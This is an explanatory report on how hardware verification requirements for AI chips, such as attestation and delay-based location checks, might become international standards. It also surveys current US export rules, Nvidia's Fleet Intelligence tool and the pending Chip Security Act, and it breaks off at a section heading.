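# How hardware verification requirements for AI chips become international standards

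## What is a verification requirement for a chip, and what makes a standard international?

A verification requirement for an AI chip is a rule that someone other than the chip's holder must be able to check some fact about it. The fact may be which country the chip is in, whether it is genuine, who is using it or what it is computing. Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips are interested in such rules because they have few ways of knowing where the chips go after the sale. Some researchers also see the rules as groundwork for future AI agreements between states, in which each side would want evidence of what the other was doing.

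As of early December 2026, these requirements exist mainly as bills in the US Congress, conditions one company places on its customers, and research proposals. Whether any could become an international standard depends partly on what "standard" means, and people in this debate use the word for several different things.

### The chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100 and the later Blackwell generation. Developers of the most capable models link many of these chips together, in some cases more than 100,000 H100s, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule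 aimed at them leaves almost all other electronics unaffected.

Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia dominates design, partly because its customers' programs have depended on its software for years. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, estimates that the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A factory for these chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration is a large part of the case for regulating AI through hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a government that can impose rules on two or three companies can cover nearly every advanced chip in the world.

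### Why check a chip after the sale?

According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, US regulations prohibit exporting advanced AI chips to arms-embargoed countries, including China, without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers these export controls. Before a sale, the exporter checks the buyer's name against the Entity List, BIS's list of blacklisted organisations. After the sale, neither the exporter nor BIS has a reliable way to find out who holds the chip.

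That check is easy to beat. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors had seen them there, he shipped them to China.

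Nvidia long denied that its most advanced products were being smuggled. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang also said that Megaspeed, a customer now under US investigation, had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by the company, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Whether or not Megaspeed smuggled chips, Huang's account illustrates that in-person inspection depends on the holder's cooperation. The holder could also evade a check built into the hardware by unplugging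 the chip, but whoever was expecting a reply would at least notice that none came.

Better checks might also let governments restrict less. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that location checks would soon persuade Washington to drop its existing controls, because that would require extremely high confidence. They think the checks could more plausibly spare third countries from new controls. But BIS has since introduced a new licence requirement, with some exceptions, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

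International agreements are the more distant reason. If two rival states agreed to limit some kind of AI development, each would fear that the other was cheating, and that fear could push either to break the limits first. Reliable evidence of compliance would reduce the fear. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers computing power a promising source of such evidence, because large data centres are physical, countable and hard to hide. It also reports that experts disagree sharply about whether chips themselves could supply evidence that hostile states would accept. Optimists say it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while pessimists think it is impossible.

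### Four facts that could be verified

Writers categorize verification requirements for chips differently, but most proposals concern a chip's location, its identity and integrity, its user, or its use.

Location currently gets most of the attention. Export controls usually require knowing which country a chip is in, not which building. The leading proposal is to time a chip's replies to a server at a known place, which limits how far away the chip can be. CNAS listed country-level location checks among the measures the US could implement immediately. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a later survey of the field, repeats earlier researchers' finding that no reliable method exists for establishing where an exported chip is. Both can be right, because a check that catches a careless reseller may fail against a determined one.

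Identity and integrity checks are meant to establish which chip is being checked and whether it is running the software its maker approved. Smugglers relabel chips before shipping them on, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a serial number on the casing is weak evidence of identity. A location check depends on firmly establishing the chip's identity, because otherwise a chip still in Malaysia could respond in place of one that has gone to Shenzhen.

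Knowing a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, because a company can rent computing power in a foreign data centre without importing any components. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's own tracking tool. The November BIS rule addresses this gap. It requires a licence, anywhere in the world, for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries. Identifying a customer's parent company takes contracts, corporate records and checks on who is paying, because timing signals cannot establish it.

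Use means what the chip computes, such as how large a training run is, how many chips work on it together, and whether the developer applied the safety tests it promised. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but relied on their word. Hardware could in principle confirm such a report. However, checking use is the most intrusive of the four checks, since the computation may contain a company's most valuable secrets, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that the necessary firmware (the low-level software built into a device) does not yet exist.

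A genuine, untampered chip in a licensed Malaysian data centre could pass every location and integrity check while a company in Shanghai uses it remotely to train a model. Unless a requirement that chips be "verifiable" specifies what must be verified, such as a chip's location, its integrity or who is using it, it is unclear which problem the requirement is meant to solve.

### Attestation, root of trust and verifier

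Three technical terms recur throughout the debate.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs with a secret key stored inside it, so a recipient can tell that the statement came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way.

The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds the secret key and that every other check depends on. An attacker who extracts the key can forge statements. A root of trust in hardware is harder to tamper with than one in firmware, but the maker cannot easily fix a flaw in it after the sale.

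The verifier is the party that checks the signed statement, usually by comparing it with a list of expected values. The verifier may be the maker, a government, an auditor or an international body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, distinguishes the verifier from the "relying party", which acts on the result.

Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners and operators of Nvidia data-centre chips, shows how one company can fill several of these roles. As Nvidia describes it, a program on the customer's server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them using certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's verification service then compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Anyone can read the program's source code, but Nvidia supplies the root of trust, the reference values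 and the verdict, so BIS would be relying on Nvidia's word if it used the result in an audit.

### Law, specification, de facto standard, formal standard

What would it mean for the requirement "the chip must show which country it is in" to be "the standard"?

A verification requirement could be a legal one, set by a law or regulation that names who must comply and what happens if they don't. The nearest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2026, and senators put a companion version into the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The Act was still a bill on 3 December 2026. The version introduced in 2025 let manufacturers choose the method. Standards specialists call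 a rule like this, which prescribes only the result, a performance requirement. A design requirement would prescribe the technique itself, such as a timed reply to a server.

To comply with that requirement, an engineer would next need a technical specification, a document precise enough to build from. It would settle which key signs the reply, how many servers must time it, how close to a border a chip can be before the answer becomes "unknown", and what happens when the network is slow. A specification binds nobody, so a company can publish one and every competitor can ignore it.

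A practice can become a de facto standard without a vote if most of the market follows it. Nvidia took a step in this direction on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it will require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company now presents the service as a way to verify the location and identity of its products. The requirement is a condition set by a supplier, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

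Customers may still comply. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with business in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for chips. De facto standards often spread this way, because buyers adopt them to get something else. The tool is not yet used widely enough to be one. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, but one of the largest new data centres can house several times that number. One supplier's tool also would not become the practice of the whole market unless rival chipmakers adopted something compatible.

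A formal international standard is a document that a recognised international standards body has adopted under its published procedure. In the example, it might define what counts as proof that a chip is in a given country, how certain the proof must be and how a laboratory should test a product's claim. The standard is international because of who may take part in the process and how they decide, not because of how widely it is used. A standard adopted by a vote of national delegations is international from the day it is published, even if no one ever applies it. Nvidia's software is not an international standard, although it runs in dozens of countries.

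Governments do not fully agree on which standards bodies qualify as international. European Union law names three: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The United States looks at how open and balanced a body's procedure is, so organisations such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also qualify.

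These categories can overlap and influence one another. A regulator can cite a formal standard in a rule, which gives a voluntary document legal force in that country. A standards body can also adopt a company's specification nearly unchanged.

### Who can compel whom

The bodies involved differ mostly in what they can force others to do.

| Kind of body | Examples | Can compel | Cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
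| Regulator | BIS | Companies within its legal reach to meet a condition, on pain of penalties | Other governments to adopt the same rule |
| Industry consortium | Trusted Computing Group, a chip and computer industry body | Members to follow its membership terms, for example on patents | Anyone to build or buy a product that follows its specification |
| International standards body | ISO, IEC, ITU | Participants to follow its drafting and voting procedure | Any state or company to apply the finished standard |
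| Certifier | Accredited test laboratories and auditors | A maker that wants the certificate to submit its product and correct faults | Makers to seek a certificate, unless a law or a buyer demands one |

Certifiers carry out conformity assessment, the testing or auditing that shows whether a product meets a standard. The table omits chipmakers because they set rules only for their own customers, though Nvidia's large market share means its rules apply to many people.

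A search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no adopted international standard for verifying an AI chip's location or use, though such a search could easily miss a committee draft or an obscure technical document. Older sources are consistent with this result. In December 2024, CNAS recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology work with the IEEE and ISO on security standards for AI hardware, which was still to be done. A year later, Ruiloba Portilla, who used AI search tools to help gather existing hardware-security standards, reported that the protected computing environments on chips from different makers still had no universal attestation protocol.

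## How can a chip prove where it is and what it is running?

Delay-based location checks combine the chip's attestation, which identifies the chip and its firmware, with the time its reply takes, which limits how far away it can be. Finding out what the chip is computing is much harder, and most work on it is still at the research stage.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation begins in the factory. The maker gives each chip its own private key and locks that key inside the root of trust, where ordinary software cannot read it. Only the private key can produce the chip's signatures, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. The maker puts the public key in a certificate, a short document stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and signs the certificate with its own master key.

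Each time the chip starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash of each piece. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different number. Code that nobody can change after manufacture runs first and hashes the firmware that runs next. That firmware then hashes whatever loads after it, and so on. Because the chip hashes each piece before running it, malicious firmware has no chance to erase the record of itself.

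The verifier sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before. The chip combines this number with its stored measurements, signs the result and sends it back. Without the random number, a smuggler could record one valid reply in Malaysia and replay it for years after the chip had left.

The verifier then checks that the maker signed the certificate and has not since revoked it, that the public key in the certificate matches the signature on the reply, and that the reply contains the right random number. Finally, it checks that the measurements match the reference values, a list of hashes for firmware that the maker has approved.

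A mismatch at the last step often has a harmless cause. A data centre that is one update behind will report hashes that are no longer on the list, so someone has to decide how old firmware is allowed to be. A match shows that the chip started with approved firmware, but approved firmware can still contain flaws.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares attestation to a check that mobile networks already make. A phone sends its identification number when it joins a network, and the network rejects the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones. A thief who manages to change the number defeats this check. A chip's signed reply is stronger evidence because knowing the chip's serial number is not enough to forge its signature.

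### Timing the reply

The random number also makes it possible to time the chip. A chip cannot sign a number before receiving it, so it cannot send its reply early. A landmark server, which sits at a known place, notes when the challenge leaves and when the signed reply comes back. The distance to the chip then has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, and *t* is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back.

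Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds (ms). Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km per ms, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 600 km away. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 400 km. The chip that signed the reply therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is some 2,600 km from Singapore. Even in a straight line at the speed of light, a signal would need more than 17 ms for that round trip, and in fibre about 26 ms.

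The reply only places the chip within 600 km of Singapore, an area that also includes Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra. This is often precise enough for export controls, where it can be sufficient to show that a chip is not in a restricted country. IAPS considered this narrower check probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but found that locating a chip anywhere in the world still had unresolved issues.

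Even the narrower problem is harder near a border. If a data centre is 150 km from the Chinese border, a landmark right next to it would need a reply within 1 ms to rule China out. A landmark further away would leave even less room for delay. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests dense networks of landmarks near the places where diversion is most likely.

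#### Delay can only widen the circle

A chip's holder can easily delay a reply, for example by sending it along a roundabout route, but added delay never makes a distant chip look close. If the reply takes 20 ms instead of 4 ms, the limit grows from 600 km to 3,000 km. The circle then includes both Shenzhen and Singapore, so the landmark's measurement can't show which city the chip is in.

Network congestion also delays replies, so it can raise false alarms about chips that have not moved. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, attributes some of these errors to treating congestion as fixed when it changes with traffic. A simple remedy is to repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If 99 replies take 20 ms and one takes 4 ms, the chip is still within 600 km, because a signal cannot travel faster than light.

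Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless warn that smugglers could shorten response times as well as lengthen them, by using high-speed connections or leasing dark fibre (unused optical cable). This is consistent with the formula because the two claims concern different ways of turning time into distance. A verifier may use the speed of light as the limit, or it may use past measurements of how fast internet traffic usually travels. Usual speeds give smaller and more useful circles, but a smuggler with a faster connection than usual can make a chip seem closer than it is.

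For example, suppose a verifier has learned that ordinary traffic in the region covers about 100 km per millisecond. A chip in Shenzhen with a clean fibre link to Singapore replies in 26 ms, or 13 ms each way. The verifier would conclude that the chip is within 1,300 km of Singapore, when it is about 2,600 km away. Using the speed of light would give a limit of 3,900 km, which correctly includes Shenzhen. The speed-of-light limit is safer, but it produces larger circles, so it needs more landmarks closer to the chips.

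#### Processing time

The chip also needs time to compute its reply. If signing takes 2 of the 4 ms in the example, the signal travelled for only 2 ms, and the chip is within 300 km. A verifier who ignores processing time still gets a correct limit on the distance, but it is 150 km too large for every millisecond the chip spent computing.

If the verifier subtracts too large an allowance for processing time, a chip can appear closer than it is. Suppose the verifier subtracts 15 ms, but a chip in Shenzhen signs in 1 ms. Its reply could reach Singapore after a little over 18 ms. The remaining 3 ms or so would place the chip within about 500 km of Singapore. It is better to keep the timed part of the exchange very short. The chip can send back a quick answer that depends on its key and the challenge, then sign the full record after the timing ends.

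#### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is usually accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, according to IAPS. But a GPS receiver needs a clear satellite signal, which it may not get inside a data centre. Equipment costing about $200 can also send the receiver a false signal, which would cause the chip to sign the wrong coordinates.

Network addresses are also weak evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Lava could not pinpoint the chips' physical location.

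### Where the timing check fails

A chip has to be powered and connected before it can reply, so delay-based verification reveals little about the period between export and installation, when chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because a smuggler may divert a shipment before anyone has switched on the chips, in which case the landmark will receive no reply rather than a suspicious one.

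A chip that stops replying to location checks may have been smuggled to Shenzhen, but it may also be in storage, behind a misconfigured firewall or broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, whose operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of one million chips would lose about 4,500 a year to hardware faults alone, and these would stop replying even though they had not been smuggled.

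With a registry of each chip's owner and intended location, the verifier would know which chips should respond and could ask the owner of any chip that didn't to account for it. BIS has received proposals for such a registry, but keeping it accurate would require tracking resales and repairs, which foreign resellers may not report.

Some proposals would restrict chips automatically. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists geofencing, which limits what a chip does outside set boundaries, alongside GPS and ping-based methods. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable a chip or reduce its capabilities if nobody could verify its location. That would make diversion much less attractive, but a network fault could then shut down a data centre that had broken no rules. A system that only reports locations cannot restrict the chips.

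The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that adversaries with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use the key to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, and the timing measurements would accurately reflect the computer's location instead of the chip's. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its hardware fingerprint, a set of measurable characteristics of the individual device, instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests are weak evidence of how it would perform on a fleet of a million chips, where an error rate of even 0.1% would misidentify a thousand.

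An adversary who controls a landmark can also report false times, without touching the chip or the network. Comparing times from several landmarks run by different operators would make this harder.

The method could still be useful for export enforcement. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check could give BIS an early signal and raise smugglers' risk of getting caught. This argument is persuasive for large smuggling operations, which have to keep thousands of chips hidden, but less so for an agreement between rival states, where one side could have the money, the expertise and a strong motive to defeat the check.

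### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Timing is one of several ways to check a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald compared methods that they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assessed a similar set on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The table combines both sources' findings. The middle three columns show Avellar and Grunewald's grades, not measured detection rates.

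| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Does it meet CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Not among the categories CSET compared |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Remote video inspection with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | No |
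| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive | Yes |

Unlike a landmark, on-site inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and examine equipment that is switched off, but they can be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check that equipment works, and that they could confirm a chip's identity by switching it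 on and requesting an attestation. An inspection combined with a signed reply is more convincing than either alone, since a dummy server cannot sign and only an inspector can see what is in the warehouse.

Video is cheaper than sending inspectors, but the auditor has to confirm that the footage is real and live. Staff at the site could replay an old recording or use AI to generate a false feed. The auditor can make this harder by asking them to do something unpredictable, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Fixed cameras can also carry their own certificate and key, so the auditor can check which camera produced the footage. This is attestation applied to a camera instead of a chip, and it has similar weaknesses.

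A random return request asks an owner to deliver a particular chip, chosen by serial number, to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The idea relies on simple statistics. If an owner has diverted a share *f* of its chips, the probability that *n* random requests will include at least one diverted chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 10% of the chips were missing, 30 requests would select at least one of them about 96% of the time. If 1% were missing, they would do so only about 26% of the time. The method is therefore much better at catching large diversions than small ones. It would add little work for data centres, which already swap out faulty chips, but embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica.

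The two reports disagree about this method. Avellar and Grunewald rate it "High" because the short deadline suggests that the chip was already in the country. CSET excludes mail-in inspections, the closest equivalent in its comparison, and one of its authors, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and ping-based verification are secure enough. A flight from southern China to much of Southeast Asia takes only a few hours, so a well-organised smuggler might be able to bring a chip back in time. The smuggler would still have to pay for the trip and cross another border, but the "High" rating looks generous if the deadline is 48 hours.

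#### Which check finds more chips for the money?

Feldgoise said that CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much ping-based verification and inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario. This is plausible, because a landmark can test another thousand chips at almost no extra cost, while an inspector has to travel to every new site.

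The result favours timing as the routine check, but inspections are still needed because a missing reply only gives BIS a lead, which someone must then investigate. CSET recommends a centralised ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar combination. CSET also cautions that the limitations of location verification have received too little attention. Feldgoise expects the extra cost to deter some smugglers but says the size of that effect can't be known.

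Estimates of the cost of a timing system have grown. In 2024 IAPS thought a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for developing the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Spread across a million chips, even $12.5 million a year would be $12.50 per chip annually, and each chip sells for thousands of dollars or more. Investigating alarms and keeping a registry up to date would cost extra.

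Location verification is at an early stage. Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has since developed a feature that uses communication delays to its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. AI Frontiers reports that the chips already have the necessary communication hardware, so Nvidia would only need to update the firmware. That would establish whether a chip can respond to a location check, but a much larger trial, with people trying to cheat, would be needed to measure how often the results are correct.

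### Verifying what the chip computes

Attestation can show which firmware a chip started with and, in some systems, which programs run on top of it. But the same program can train a small model or a very large one, depending on the data and how long it runs, so verifying how a chip is used requires information about the computation itself.

A rule might apply to training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 100,000 chips working for 29 days or 10,000 chips working for 290 days. No single chip's work would look unusual, so the verifier would have to add up the work of many chips, show that it belonged to the same run, and make sure that nobody had left out a second data centre.

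Location data could help a little. IAPS suggests that regulators could look for large clusters of chips in one region and roughly estimate the size of model they could train. But a large cluster might be serving millions of customers rather than training a model. O'Gara and colleagues discuss hardware that could verify how a cluster is configured and, if regulations authorised it, limit how many chips can be connected to each other. A limit on connections would be easier to check than a count of operations, because each chip would only need to identify the others it was communicating with. But it would be a cruder rule, because it would also restrict harmless large computations.

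A verifier could also check samples of the work. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and give the verifier a hash of each one. The hashes would commit the developer to its records without revealing them. Later, the verifier could choose an interval at random, rerun that part of the training on trusted chips and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The rerun requires access to the model and its data, which the developer will want to keep secret. Small numerical differences between machines also mean that the results may not match exactly even if the developer was honest. This method cannot detect a training run that the developer never declared.

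Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, to check how an AI chip is used while keeping secrets inside the device. A secure processor beside the chip would monitor the data and instructions going in and out, apply rules the parties had agreed on, and report only the conclusion, such as "this run stayed below the limit". A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both processors. If someone tried to open it, the device would erase its keys or stop working.

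The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could install new rules after manufacture. A chip might start with a rule about the size of a training run and later receive one about safety tests. Nobody would have to replace the hardware whenever the rules changed, but whoever could sign an update would have great power. Two rival states would probably insist that neither could sign one alone. They would also want to inspect the design and check that the finished devices matched it.

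FlexHEGs are much less mature than location checks. The enclosure would have to survive years in the hands of a government that might want to break it, while letting out the heat of a data-centre chip. The secure processor would have to keep up with the chip it monitored. Ruiloba Portilla's point about missing firmware and the disagreement between experts that the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported also apply to FlexHEGs.

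More readily available methods don't need special hardware. For checking how chips are used, Avellar and Grunewald's one-year list contains only two methods. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, and auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to their customers as medium. Proposals for international agreements also include separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and measures that rely on people rather than machines. These could provide evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the chip.

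### What a common specification would have to fix

A verifier might be unable to use two companies' location checks together, even if both work. A common specification for delay-based verification would have to answer at least the following questions. Some of the answers would be expensive to change later, and CSET recommends that regulators start by letting companies try different methods.

- Who owns the keys? The specification must say who creates each chip's key, who signs its certificate and who can revoke it. If only the maker can do these things, every other verifier depends on the maker. A second signature from an independent body would reduce that dependence, but it would also add another organisation that someone could hack or pressure.
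- What is the message format? Chips and landmarks from different companies need to agree on what a challenge looks like, which measurements the reply contains and how the chip signs it. They also need to agree on which part of the exchange the landmark times.
- Who operates the landmarks? Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD. CSET prefers a trusted third party with BIS certification, to avoid conflicts of interest. A government outside the United States might accept neither and want landmarks of its own.
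- What is the timing threshold? This covers the signal speed in the formula, the allowance for processing and the number of attempts a chip gets. With the speed of light and no allowance, a reply to Singapore within 17 ms would be enough to exclude Shenzhen. Near a border the threshold might have to be under 1 ms.
- How often must a chip report? A monthly check could leave a diverted chip unnoticed for up to a month. More frequent checks would produce more false alarms from network faults and more information about the owner's operations. The specification should also say who chooses the moment, because an owner who knows when the next check is coming can prepare for it.
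- What does silence mean? The specification would need a grace period, a way to declare that a chip is broken or in storage, and a limit on how long an owner can keep saying so. It would also have to state what follows when the time runs out: a question to the owner, an inspection, or a command that disables the chip.

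## What do governments and chipmakers require today?

As of 4 December 2026, no US regulation in force appears to require proof of location from exported AI chips. BIS wrote such a condition into a rule in January 2025, but never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of detecting diverted chips, though inspections might be enough. The most concrete requirement comes from Nvidia, which has announced that some overseas customers must use its tracking tool.

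### The condition that BIS never enforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different terms for different groups of countries. Data-centre operators could apply to become validated end users, so that BIS would vet them once instead of reviewing every shipment. In return, they had to accept security conditions, one of which mentioned delay-based location verification.

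An operator who disliked the condition could have applied for ordinary licences instead. BIS offered easier access to chips in exchange for better evidence of their location. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would cover exports to every foreign country.

In May 2025, amid protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. The repeal abolished the validated-end-user scheme for data centres but left the general validated-end-user programme in place, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

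BIS never enforced the condition, so nobody learned from it how well timing checks work across many commercial data centres. Opponents of the Chip Security Act can therefore still call the technique untested.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The repeal was part of a larger rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, following a presidential executive order.

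An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, less than 1% of a cluster of 100,000. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low" and says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share resources and workloads.

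#### Does the rule require verification?

BIS's summary of the rule and the detailed accounts by National Law Review, WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster describe paperwork requirements. None of them mentions a condition that a chip prove its location or identity.

Exporters must obtain information on how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre doesn't supply enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight. This gives exporters a strong reason to ask, but they still rely on the data centre's own answers.

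Exporters must also file monthly reports to use one of the rule's exceptions. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil don't need the new licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead report the transaction's parties, destination, product, quantity and date to BIS. National Law Review's list of the required details does not include serial numbers. BIS could learn from such a report that a company had sent 500 chips to Malaysia, but not whether a particular chip found in Shenzhen was one of them.

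The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to a company in Shanghai, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

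#### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to remote access. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the new rule without it.

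BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual origin as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

Congress may settle the question of BIS's authority. The AI Overwatch Act, a separate bill on chip sales to China, contains provisions on remote access. Nvidia says it supports legislation that would give the new BIS rules explicit legal backing.

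### The Chip Security Act

The AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act have both become part of the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence bill. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

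In November, lawmakers circulated revised language for several chip bills. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Republican speaker of the House and the leader of the House Democrats both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. People familiar with the negotiations told Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes".

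As of 4 December, negotiators had not published the final text of the defence bill, and Congress still had to pass it. Congress probably will, since it has passed one every year for about half a century. But it is not yet clear what the Chip Security Act will require, because "minimal changes" could mean changes to the version a House committee approved in March, an amendment from June, or one of the drafts that circulated in November.

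#### How the requirement changed

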